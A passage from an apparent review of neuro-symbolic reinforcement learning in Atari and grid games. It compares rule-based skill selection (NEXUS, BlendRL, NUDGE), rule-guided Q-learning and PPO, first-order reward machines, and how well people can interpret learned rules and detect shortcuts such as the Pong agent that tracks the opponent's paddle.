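Blending with rules worked better than blending with a neural network. The average return with rules was 186 in Kangaroo and 39.9 in Seaquest, compared with 91.6 and 17.8 with a network. The network also split control less evenly between the two policies, so it seems more prone to the collapse that the entropy bonus is supposed to prevent.

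### Rules that choose among neural skills

In NEXUS, a system by Emunds and colleagues, each neural network learns one skill, such as fighting or surfacing, and a rule-based meta-policy decides at every step which skill controls the agent.

Every skill has its own reward function. In Seaquest, the rescue skill earns reward when the number of collected divers rises, and the surfacing skill earns 0.1 when the oxygen refills. The fighting skill earns 1 when the score rises and loses 1 when the player loses a life.

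All the skills learn from the same experience. If the submarine picks up a diver while the fighting skill is in control, the rescue skill receives a reward for that step and learns from it, although it did not choose the action. This works because Q-learning can estimate the value of one policy from actions chosen by another.

The simplest version of NEXUS has a neural meta-policy, which estimates the environment's return for each skill and picks the highest. An observer can see which skill is active but not why. The symbolic version replaces this network with fixed rules. For Seaquest they are:

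1. If oxygen is low or all six divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Exactly one rule applies in any state, so a reader can trace every choice of skill to a single condition. "Close" means less than 40 pixels away, and "low" means an oxygen value below 10.

The neuro-symbolic version uses rules only to restrict which skills the agent can choose. The rules always allow fighting, and they allow rescuing if a diver is available and surfacing if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. A network then picks the allowed skill with the highest estimated return. If oxygen is low, an enemy is near and a diver is in view, the symbolic agent surfaces. The neuro-symbolic agent can choose any of the three skills, so if its estimates are 4.1 for fighting, 3.8 for surfacing and 3.0 for rescuing,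 it fights.

Such choices are common. Emunds and colleagues report that the Seaquest agent used its rescue skill in about 20% of all steps, which was 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it. The rules must therefore have allowed it in about two thirds of all steps, and in each of those the network had at least two skills to choose from. The agent surfaced in 70% of the steps where the rules allowed it to, and did something else in the other 30%. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the network's choices with random ones, performance dropped in both Atari games, more sharply in Seaquest.

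### NEXUS with and without enemies

Emunds and colleagues trained each agent with six random seeds. Besides the score, they measured progress towards the goal stated in the game's manual, because an agent can earn many points while ignoring that goal. For Seaquest, this measure is the number of divers, and for Kangaroo it is how much of a level the agent climbs. Values above 100% presumably include floors of the next level. PQN is the neural Q-learning method that NEXUS builds on.

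| Agent | Seaquest: score | Seaquest: divers | Divers without enemies | Kangaroo: score | Kangaroo: level | Level without threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 550 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 950 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 1,889 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 1,030 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 909 | 86% | 72% |
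| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1,522 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 1,956 | 102% | 118% |

All three versions of NEXUS make more progress than the neural agents in the standard games. Many of the score differences are too uncertain to rank the agents. For instance, the neural version's Kangaroo score averages 1,889, with a standard deviation of 1,771.

Removing the enemies from Seaquest separates the agents more clearly. The score of the symbolic version of NEXUS rises from 2,229 to 9,417, while the neural version, PPO and PQN all score zero. The neural version has the same kind of separately trained skills as the symbolic one, so the difference between them must come largely from how each chooses among its skills.

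The results in Kangaroo are less favourable. Emunds and colleagues describe small drops when the threats are removed, but the symbolic version falls from 84% of a level to 52%. The navigation skill is a more likely cause than the rules, because its network was trained with monkeys on the screen and may behave differently when they are gone. The rules should still work, since the skill for handling enemies is not needed when there are none.

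BlendRL does better than NEXUS on every measure of progress in the table. Emunds and colleagues attribute how well BlendRL and NUDGE perform without threats mainly to extensive hand-written logic, and argue that NEXUS needs less manual work. BlendRL's Kangaroo score of 1,956 is less than a sixth of the 12,619 reported in its own paper. The two papers use different implementations of the games, and the changes to Kangaroo may account for more of the gap. Neither score reliably measures how well BlendRL plays Kangaroo in general.

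Learning the skills separately did improve performance. Emunds and colleagues also trained single networks on combinations of the same skill rewards, including one that switched between rewards according to the symbolic meta-policy. These agents learned some of the behaviours, such as surfacing, but did not coordinate them and earned far less than NEXUS.

They also tested NEXUS in Crafter, a Minecraft-like game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights, and has to eat, drink and sleep. With a billion frames of training, NEXUS learned all five of its skills, while the neural baseline learned only some. NEXUS performed as well or better when the researchers removed the need to drink. Crafter requires longer plans than the Atari games, so these results are the best evidence that the method is useful beyond Atari.

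### When the object positions are wrong

These experiments give the agent the true objects directly from the game. To imitate a detector, Emunds and colleagues dropped each object 10% of the time and added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. A dropped object kept its previous position, as it would in a system that tracks objects between frames. This test is milder than the one in *BlendRL*, where missed objects disappeared.

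Adding noise only after training greatly reduced every agent's performance in Seaquest, although the versions with rules still rescued a fairly high number of divers. NEXUS lost only a little performance when it also trained with noise. In Kangaroo, adding noise after training improved every agent's performance. Emunds and colleagues suggest that noise encouraged exploration and prevented overfitting, but this could explain the improvement only in agents that trained with noise, not in those that trained without it.

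### What people had to supply

NEXUS needs a description of the game and someone to check what a language model produces from it. Emunds and colleagues gave GPT-4o the original Atari manuals and asked it for skills, reward functions and a meta-policy. They kept most of the structure it produced but changed many of the details.

Some of GPT-4o's original output would have caused serious errors. In Seaquest, it calculated the number of collected divers as six minus the number with valid positions in the scene, so an empty sea would count as six rescued divers and send the submarine to the surface. Its test for a nearby threat checked for collisions, so the skill for avoiding obstacles would have started too late. The meta-policy built on these functions still looks correct, since its rules are to surface if all the divers are on board and to avoid obstacles if a threat is near.

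The researchers replaced the diver calculation with the game's own counter, set the distance and oxygen thresholds, and reordered the priorities. They dropped the skill for avoiding obstacles and moved its penalty for dying into the fighting skill. For Crafter, they wrote all the reward functions themselves and put combat ahead of survival in the rules. They also derived the neuro-symbolic rules by hand. A language model saved them some work, but the final agents depend on human judgment about how to play.

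### Rules as advice to a learner

Rules can also influence training without controlling the finished agent. This requires less of them, since the network can learn whatever they leave out.

*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to deep Q-learning. The learner normally takes a random action with probability ε, which starts high and falls during training, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The paper's method, SR-DQN, changes both kinds of choice by giving each action a weight w, which is ρ if a rule recommends the action and 1 − ρ if not.

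With five actions, one recommendation and ρ = 0.8, random exploration picks the recommended action with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5 instead of 0.2. When the learner relies on its estimates, it first multiplies them:

```
adjusted Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) · (1 + ε · w)
```

At ε = 0.3, the factor is 1.24 for the recommended action and 1.06 for the others. A recommended action with an estimated value of 0.50 therefore scores 0.62 and beats an alternative estimated at 0.55, which scores 0.58. The formula works as intended only when the estimates are positive. If an untrained network gives both actions the value −0.5, the multiplication lowers the recommended action's score more than the other's.

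*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes the rules for DoorKey that another program learned on a 5 × 5 grid with one key and reuses them in larger grids, with five random seeds per method. On an 8 × 8 grid with one key, all the methods performed about equally well. With two or four keys, SR-DQN got more than twice the return of ordinary deep Q-learning. On a 16 × 16 grid, only SR-DQN got acceptable returns with one or two keys, and every method failed with four. Checking the rules added at most 5% to the training time.

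*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* offers two similar methods for PPO. H-PPO-Product multiplies the network's probability for each recommended action by up to 2, then rescales all probabilities so they add up to 1. With a factor of 2, the probability of the only recommended action would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.33. The factor shrinks to 1 as training proceeds.

H-PPO-SymLoss adds a term to the training objective without changing how the agent selects actions. It turns the rules into a reference policy, which might give a recommended action a probability of 0.5 and each of four others 0.125. If an action turns out better than expected, the term pushes its probability up only until it reaches 1.2 times the reference value. In this example, the limit is 0.6 for the recommended action and 0.15 for each of the others. The term can strengthen a good action only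 after the agent has tried it, so it does little to help the agent find its first success.

The results fit this explanation. H-PPO-Product came close to the best possible return even on a 16 × 16 DoorKey grid with four keys. H-PPO-SymLoss learned more slowly at first but reached the highest returns in the harder tasks of OfficeWorld, a grid where the agent delivers items and visits rooms.

### When the advice is incomplete or wrong

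These papers transfer rules from easy tasks to harder ones, so some rules no longer fit. One OfficeWorld task requires both coffee and mail, but the rules come from a task with coffee alone. They send the agent to the office as soon as it has the coffee, even though it may still have to fetch the mail. H-PPO-Product learned fastest at first but levelled off at a return slightly above 0.65, lower than that of H-PPO-SymLoss. The misleading rule may be one reason for the lower return, although its influence faded during training.

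In WaterWorld, the agent has to touch moving balls in a given order of colours. The rules cover red and then green, but the harder tasks also require blue and then cyan. H-PPO-Product still did best on the harder tasks, while H-PPO-SymLoss did worse than PPO without any rules. Across the three domains, a high constant weight on the extra term often suppressed exploration.

SR-DQN was sensitive to ρ, which sets how far the learner trusts the rules. Its returns fell when ρ was 0.5 or less and when it was close to 1. At 0.5 all the actions have the same weight, so the rules have no effect. Too much trust is harmful because the rules come from simplified tasks. In DoorKey, ε never falls below 0.3, so with ρ = 0.8 an alternative has to look at least 17% better than a recommended action before the learner prefers it during training. The learner could therefore keep following a slightly wrong rule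 for a long time.

Neither paper tests false rules, such as advice to fetch a key of the wrong colour. The experiments show that learners can benefit from incomplete advice, but not how much false advice they can tolerate.

Guidance also preserves the least of the original readability. In their standard settings, both PPO methods reduce the rules' influence to zero by the end of training, so a neural network chooses every action. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* claims that adding rules improves interpretability, but its experiments measure only returns and computing time. The rules show what advice the network received, but the network may have learned to act differently.

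### Logic in the description of the task

A rule can describe the task instead of how to do it. A reward machine does this with a small set of states that track progress. It moves to a new state when certain events happen and gives a reward when the task is complete. The current state serves as memory, so the agent can tell apart situations that look the same but come at different stages of the task.

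Most reward machines use propositional logic, which has no variables. Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, introduce first-order reward machines and illustrate them with a grid of coloured checkpoints. The agent must visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal. With two yellow checkpoints, 0 and 1, and two blue ones, 4 and 5, a propositional machine has six states because it has to record which yellow checkpoints the agent has visited. The first-order machine has four:

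```
start → all yellow visited → a blue one visited → done
```

With ten yellow checkpoints, the propositional machine would need a state for each of the 1,024 possible sets of visited checkpoints, while the first-order machine would still have four states.

To check "all yellow", the machine keeps a record of what the agent has encountered since entering the current state. If the agent visits 0, then 4, then 1, the record contains every yellow checkpoint, so the machine moves to the next state and clears the record. The visit to blue checkpoint 4 therefore doesn't count, and the agent has to return to 4 or visit 5 before going to the goal.

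Smaller machines are also easier to learn from records of past episodes. The learner has to consider (U − 2)(U − 1)k possible edges, where U is the number of states, including one for failure, and k is the maximum number of alternative edges between two states. The propositional machine has 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 possible edges, and the first-order one has 3 × 4 × 1 = 12. With ten yellow checkpoints, the propositional machine would have more than two million. Ardon and colleagues report learning first-order machines for tasks where existing methods fail, and that their machines also improved learning speed and transfer between tasks. Several agents share the learning of the neural policies for one machine.

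A learned machine can look correct when read and still be wrong, because the program takes its list of objects from the recorded episodes. If the agent has never encountered a third yellow checkpoint, "all yellow" means only the two it knows, and the machine moves on too early. The agent pursues this wrong goal until a later episode contradicts the machine. The learner then rejects the machine, because it accepts only machines that fit every recorded episode.

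### Errors inside the network's share

In all these systems, the rules describe the agent's goal, or at least the goal someone gave it, and a neural network determines how the agent pursues it. A fault in the network does not change the rules.

BlendRL can make such a fault look like a decision by the rules. In the worked example, the agent went right with a probability of 0.114, of which the network contributed 0.098, or about 86%. An observer who saw this move would find a matching rule about the ladder, but the move would usually have come from the network.

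*BlendRL* supplements its rules with other explanations, including highlighted image regions for the network. In its case study, when the network was in control, the logic policy's explanation could leave out a monkey right next to the player. The network's highlighting picked out relevant objects, but with a lot of noise. *BlendRL* also uses a language model to write explanations in English. The model receives the task, the facts from the logic policy and the action taken, but no information about the network. It can still produce a sensible reason for an action the network chose.

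The blending weight can also override an action rule that seems to guarantee a behaviour. In Seaquest, one action rule sends the player up when oxygen is low. But in the blending rules, low oxygen has a weight of only 0.02 in favour of the logic policy, while a nearby enemy has a weight of 0.98 in favour of the network. If oxygen_low is fully true and an enemy is close to degree 0.5, dividing by the sum gives β ≈ 0.96, so the network almost entirely determines whether the submarine goes up for air. Someone could discover this from the blending rules and their weights, but not from the action rules, and a blending network would have no readable rules to check.

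NEXUS makes faults easier to locate, because researchers can log which skill was active and measure each skill against its own reward. But a skill's name doesn't always match what its reward measures. The "fight enemies" skill earns its reward whenever the score rises, whatever the cause. It is also the only one of the three Seaquest skills with a listed penalty for losing a life, yet the symbolic rules give surfacing priority over fighting. When oxygen is low and a shark is in the way, the rules therefore select the surfacing network, which has no direct penalty for hitting the shark.

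## Whether people can understand the learned rules

Even when rules alone control an agent, people may learn less from reading them than their form suggests. In the NUDGE paper, Delfosse and colleagues claim that humans can "fully understand" the rules that define each action. As support, they print the rules and show which facts mattered in example states. The printed rules are legible, but that doesn't establish that a reader could use them to predict the agent's next move or notice a fault. Most attempts to measure readability count rules and conditions instead of testing readers.

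### Counting rules and conditions

Emunds and colleagues compare NUDGE with their own system, NEXUS, on three measures:

- Rule size is the number of rules.
- Total length is the number of conditions in all the rule bodies together.
- Average decision path length is the average number of conditions a reader checks before reaching a decision, if every possible outcome is equally likely.

Their NUDGE policy for Seaquest has 16 rules. Two of them have one condition, two have two, eight have three and four have four, which makes 46 conditions. This is one of the longest (in simplified notation):

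```
fire_left ← same_depth(P,E), visible(E), facing_left(P), right_of(P,E)
```

Submarine P shoots left if a visible enemy E is at the same depth and P is to the right of E, facing left.

To compute the path length, Emunds and colleagues assume that a reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. Reaching a decision at the first rule takes 1 check. At the second it takes 2, at the third 6, and at the last 46:

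```
(1 + 2 + 6 + 10 + 14 + 18 + 20 + 22 + 25 + 28 + 31 + 34 + 37 + 40 + 43 + 46) / 16
= 377 / 16 = 23.56
```

The symbolic version of NEXUS has four rules for choosing a skill. The first has two conditions (oxygen is low, or all the divers are on board), the next two have one each, and the default has none. A reader who finds that oxygen is low stops after 1 check. Reaching the other three rules takes 3, 4 and 4 checks, so the average across the four is 3.

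| Seaquest policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Emunds and colleagues point out that three or four conditions fit easily into human working memory, citing the classic estimate that it holds seven items, plus or minus two.

### What the counts leave out

NUDGE evaluates all its rules together, rather than stopping at the first that applies, and combines the results according to their weights. Predicting its action may therefore require all 46 conditions, their degrees of truth and the weights. The order of the rules does not affect NUDGE's actions, but it changes the path length, which averages 20.6 checks with the shortest rules first and 28.3 with the longest first.

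Reading the rules from the top and stopping at the first one that applies can even describe a different agent. Suppose each predicate is either true or false. The third to sixth rules cover every visible enemy at the submarine's depth, whichever side it is on and whichever way the submarine faces. The seventh and eighth cover enemies above and below. One of these six rules therefore applies whenever an enemy is visible, so the reader would never use the next two rules, which are for evading a nearby enemy. NUDGE does take those two rules into account. They have identical conditions, but one moves the submarine up and the other down, so the choice between them depends on their weights.

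The comparison with NEXUS is also uneven, because NUDGE's rules choose every joystick movement, while the rules in NEXUS choose which neural network controls the joystick. Each network has three layers of 64 units and thousands of weights, and the count includes none of these weights. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that a reader can tell why NEXUS selected a skill and what the skill's training rewarded, not how the skill chooses its movements.

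By these measures, the neuro-symbolic version of NEXUS is the simplest of the three policies. But when its rules allow more than one skill, a neural network chooses among them, and Emunds and colleagues themselves call that choice only partially interpretable.

The counts also depend on where a designer puts the complexity. The designer could replace the four conditions of fire_left with a single predicate, can_hit_left(P,E), that checks all four in its code. Doing the same for the other three four-condition rules would reduce the total from 46 to 34 without changing the agent's behaviour. Renaming closeby to pred7 would make the policy much harder to read without affecting any of the three measures.

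*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes two other substitutes for human judges: the time a policy takes to compute an action and the memory it uses. They avoid the expense of user studies and allow comparisons between trees, programs and networks. But they measure the work a computer does, which also doesn't depend on names. The paper also cites user studies that support the common belief that decision trees are easier to interpret than linear formulas or neural networks, and surveys which argue that researchers should check every such belief with users.

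### How a readable rule can mislead

Predicate names can make learned rules hard to understand. NLRL's pred1 has no obvious meaning, and GRAIL's left_of_ladder was sometimes true of a ladder on another platform. The misleading name is arguably worse, because a reader can see that pred1 needs working out but has no obvious reason to check left_of_ladder.

NUDGE's rules for Loot contain a milder example. The rules for going to a door include the condition have_key(O2), where O2 is the door, which literally means that the door has a key. The intended meaning is presumably that the agent has the key to that door, but a reader has to guess this from knowledge of the game.

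Weights can mislead too, because a printed policy usually shows only the largest ones. Delfosse and colleagues print one rule from each of NUDGE's five sets of weights for Getout, and the printed weights add up to about 2.04 out of a total of 5. Some of the remaining weight may belong to the same five rules in other sets, but the rest belongs to rules that are not printed.

Rules omitted from a printout can matter when several are for the same action. Within one set, NUDGE adds up the contributions of rules that have the same head. Suppose a set gives one rule for going left a weight of 0.30 and seven rules for going right a weight of 0.10 each. If all their conditions hold, "left" gets 0.30 and "right" gets 0.70, but a printout of the top rule would show only the rule for going left.

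Explanations of single decisions can help with this, but they have to be read with care. NUDGE computes how much an action's degree of truth would change if one input fact changed slightly. In its rule for jumping, the body's value is the product of three degrees, so the result for each fact is the product of the other two. With a weight of 1, and no other rules or objects involved, the numbers look like this:

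| Fact | Enemy far: degree | Enemy far: importance | Enemy near: degree | Enemy near: importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is the agent | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| The enemy is an enemy | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| The two are close | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.48 |

Closeness ranks as the most important fact when the enemy is far away and as the least important when the enemy is near, even though the agent then has more reason to jump. The rule is the same in both states. The numbers correctly measure the effect of a small change, but someone who took them as the agent's reasons would draw the wrong conclusion.

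Delfosse and colleagues argue that NUDGE's explanations are better than those of a neural agent. In one Getout state, the neural agent's highest scores under the same method were for the key's horizontal position (1.22), the key's horizontal speed (1.21) and the enemy's vertical speed (1.10). The agent's own position did not score near the top, although it should matter for deciding which way to go. This comparison assumes that a sensible explanation is a better one, but an odd explanation would be accurate if the network did depend on the key's speed.

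### The shortcut in Pong

The best evidence that readable policies are useful comes from Pong, where neural agents tend to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered this shortcut. Heat maps had not revealed it, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a good player. When the researchers hid the opponent, which kept playing invisibly, the neural agent failed even to catch the ball. In another test, LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. A TU Darmstadt summary of the work reports that agents with perfect scores in the normal game did worse against this opponent and chose counterintuitive actions.

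The same paper introduces SCoBots, agents that process each state in steps a person can inspect:

1. The first layer lists the objects with their positions, sizes, colours and orientations. In the experiments, OCAtari supplied this list.
2. The second layer applies functions that people have chosen, such as distance, speed and the point where two paths cross.
3. A small neural network learns by PPO to choose actions from the results, and a program then converts it into a decision tree.

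People can intervene by removing objects, properties or relations. To correct the Pong agent, the researchers removed the vertical distance between the player and the opponent, which forces the agent to rely on information such as the ball's position. They can also add a reward based on the concepts:

```
extra reward = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …
```

Here each g is the value of a concept and each α is a number that a person chooses. If g is the distance between the paddle and the ball, a negative α rewards the agent for staying close to the ball.

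Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots for 20 million frames on each of nine Atari games, with three runs per game. The agents scored about as well as or better than neural agents that learned from images. Guidance from the researchers corrected the Pong shortcut, and in Kangaroo the guided agents reached 100% on a measure of level completion.

This is a success for inspection, but the people reading the rules had built the system. The trees are also hard to read. Emunds and colleagues reprint a SCoBots policy for Pong with about 30 branches. Its second test compares the ball's height with the opponent's previous height, so a reader can see that the policy depends on the opponent. But other tests subtract the ball's horizontal position from the player's height, which gives a quantity with no obvious meaning. The actions are called LEFT and RIGHT, although the paddle only moves up and down.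 According to the SCoBots paper, LEFT and RIGHT do nothing in Pong, but if that were true, an agent using this tree could never move.

Emunds and colleagues also reprint INSIGHT's equations for Pong, some of which have more than 20 terms. One equation for moving up has six terms about the player's own paddle, one about the opponent's and none about the ball. The ball appears in other equations, mostly with small coefficients, so this equation does not prove that the agent ignores the ball, but it is a good reason to test the agent against a lazy opponent. The agent learned to depend on the opponent even though its policy was readable, but readers had a chance to notice this in the equations.

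### Agents that fail at easier games

There are similar cases in games other than Pong. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on modified versions of 17 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In Freeway, for example, the cars stand still, so crossing the road is trivial. In Frostbite, the floating ice blocks are lined up and stationary. In Space Invaders, the shields are one or three pixels further to the right, a change players often don't notice.

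Easier versions of a game test for shortcuts better than harder ones, because the added difficulty could explain why an agent does worse in a harder version. For example, an agent that gets worse at crossing a road when the cars have stopped probably had not learned to cross by watching for gaps in the traffic.

The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, and every type did significantly worse over the full set of variations. SCoBots dropped the least, by 20% overall. IMPALA, a neural agent with a more complex network, stayed above human level on average. Blüml and colleagues conclude that object-centric and symbolic agents adapt better than other agents but not as well as people.

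SCoBots' average includes some complete failures. In a table by Emunds and colleagues, which takes its SCoBots scores from earlier papers, these agents score 1,055 in Seaquest and 2,777 in Kangaroo, but zero in both games when there are no enemies. NUDGE does better without enemies than with them, scoring 113 in Seaquest and 1,967 in Kangaroo, but its rules are largely hand-written, so these results are little evidence about learned rules. Blüml and colleagues list no first-order logic policy among the agents for their own tests.

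To check that the variations were not harder than the original games, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people online. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes, and then played a variation for another 15. The researchers report that people adapted far better than the agents. Practice may explain part of the difference, since people had already played for about half an hour and could keep learning during the variation, while the agents' policies were fixed. Removing enemies also removes a source of points in games like Kangaroo, so some drop in score is expected, but neither this nor practice explains a score of zero.

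### Extracted rules in the Wumpus world

Another way to get readable rules is to extract them from a trained network. *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks* (Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues, 2024) does this in Wumpus World, a textbook puzzle on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent has to find gold and return to the entrance without meeting a monster, the Wumpus, or falling into a pit. It detects a stench next to the Wumpus and a breeze next to a pit.

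The researchers compared three neural agents with a logic agent, a hand-written Prolog program that stores its observations and deduces which cells are safe. The basic neural agent has ordinary rewards, the explorative one gets extra reward for visiting new cells, and the third also has maps of past observations. For each agent, the researchers recorded observations and actions, trained a decision tree to imitate the agent, and turned every path through the tree into a rule.

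Two rules "match" if they share at least 60% of their conditions. For example, rules with the conditions {no bump, breeze, glitter} and {breeze, glitter} match because they share two of the three distinct conditions, or 67%.

| Agent | Extracted rules | Matches with logic agent | Games won | Games survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic neural | 12 | 4 | 31.5% | 71.7% |
| Explorative neural | 12 | 5 | 38.0% | 79.0% |
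| Neural with maps | 13 | 7 | 45.2% | 85.2% |
| Logic | 9 | | 50.8% | 100% |

The similarity measure used by Pawlicki and colleagues is too weak to support their suggestion that better agents reason more like the logic agent. As they define it, it compares rules' conditions but not their actions. For example, one rule extracted from the logic agent is to turn if it is at the entrance without gold and notices no breeze or bump. A rule extracted from the explorative agent has the same conditions apart from the bump, but its action is to move forward. The two rules count as a match because they share three of four conditions.

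Results on larger grids also contradict the suggestion. Between the 4 × 4 and 7 × 7 grids, the agent with maps goes from 7 matches to 16, but its win rate falls from 43.7% to 15.2%. The logic agent's win rate rises from 50.0% to 64.4%.

The logic agent allows a more useful check because its real rules are known. Each extracted tree predicted only about 70% of its agent's actions. The agent starts every game at the entrance, without gold and with no danger in the neighbouring cells. The extracted rule for this situation is to turn. Turning doesn't change the observation, so an agent following the extracted rules would keep turning in the first cell until the game ended. The real agent, however, wins half its games. The tree received only the current observation, not the agent's memory, so it could not represent the reason for moving on.

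The extracted rules are easy to read, but they do not accurately describe the agents' policies. Rudin objects to after-the-fact explanations for this reason, and here anyone can compare the explanation with the original. Pawlicki and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling the rules a partial and potentially biased picture of those policies.

### Tests with people

*ReShap* (2026) describes one of the few direct tests of whether people can follow a readable policy. Fifty participants see situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man alongside a decision tree and work out which action the tree selects. The researchers record how often participants are right and how long they take. After four situations, each participant rates their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

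This comes close to testing whether people can simulate the tree, but the test is fairly easy. The researchers chose the tree because it had the clearest rules and outperformed the neural agent, and they tested no other kind of policy. The design as described also has no control group that sees the situations without the tree, so some correct answers could come from knowing how to play Ms. Pac-Man. A trust rating measures how people feel about a policy, which may have little to do with whether they understand it.

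No comparable study of learned first-order rules seems to have been published. Emunds and colleagues leave a user study of NEXUS to future work. Results from decision trees may not carry over, because a tree gives a reader one path to follow, while a weighted logic policy can have several rules active at once. Rules with variables also require the reader to work out which objects they apply to. But one rule with variables can replace many branches of a tree, so logic policies might be easier to understand.

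The evidence that people can correct readable policies comes mainly from the systems' developers. The NUDGE researchers swapped a predicate in 3Fishes, and the SCoBots researchers removed a distance in Pong. Both groups knew their systems well and knew what they wanted to change.

A harder test would give outsiders a policy with a known fault. They could read the rules of a Pong agent that follows its opponent, predict what the agent will do when the opponent stands still, and try to repair the policy. Running the original and repaired agents in LazyEnemy would show whether the predictions were right and the repair worked. Comparing these participants with a second group that saw only heat maps or videos of the agent would show how much the rules helped.
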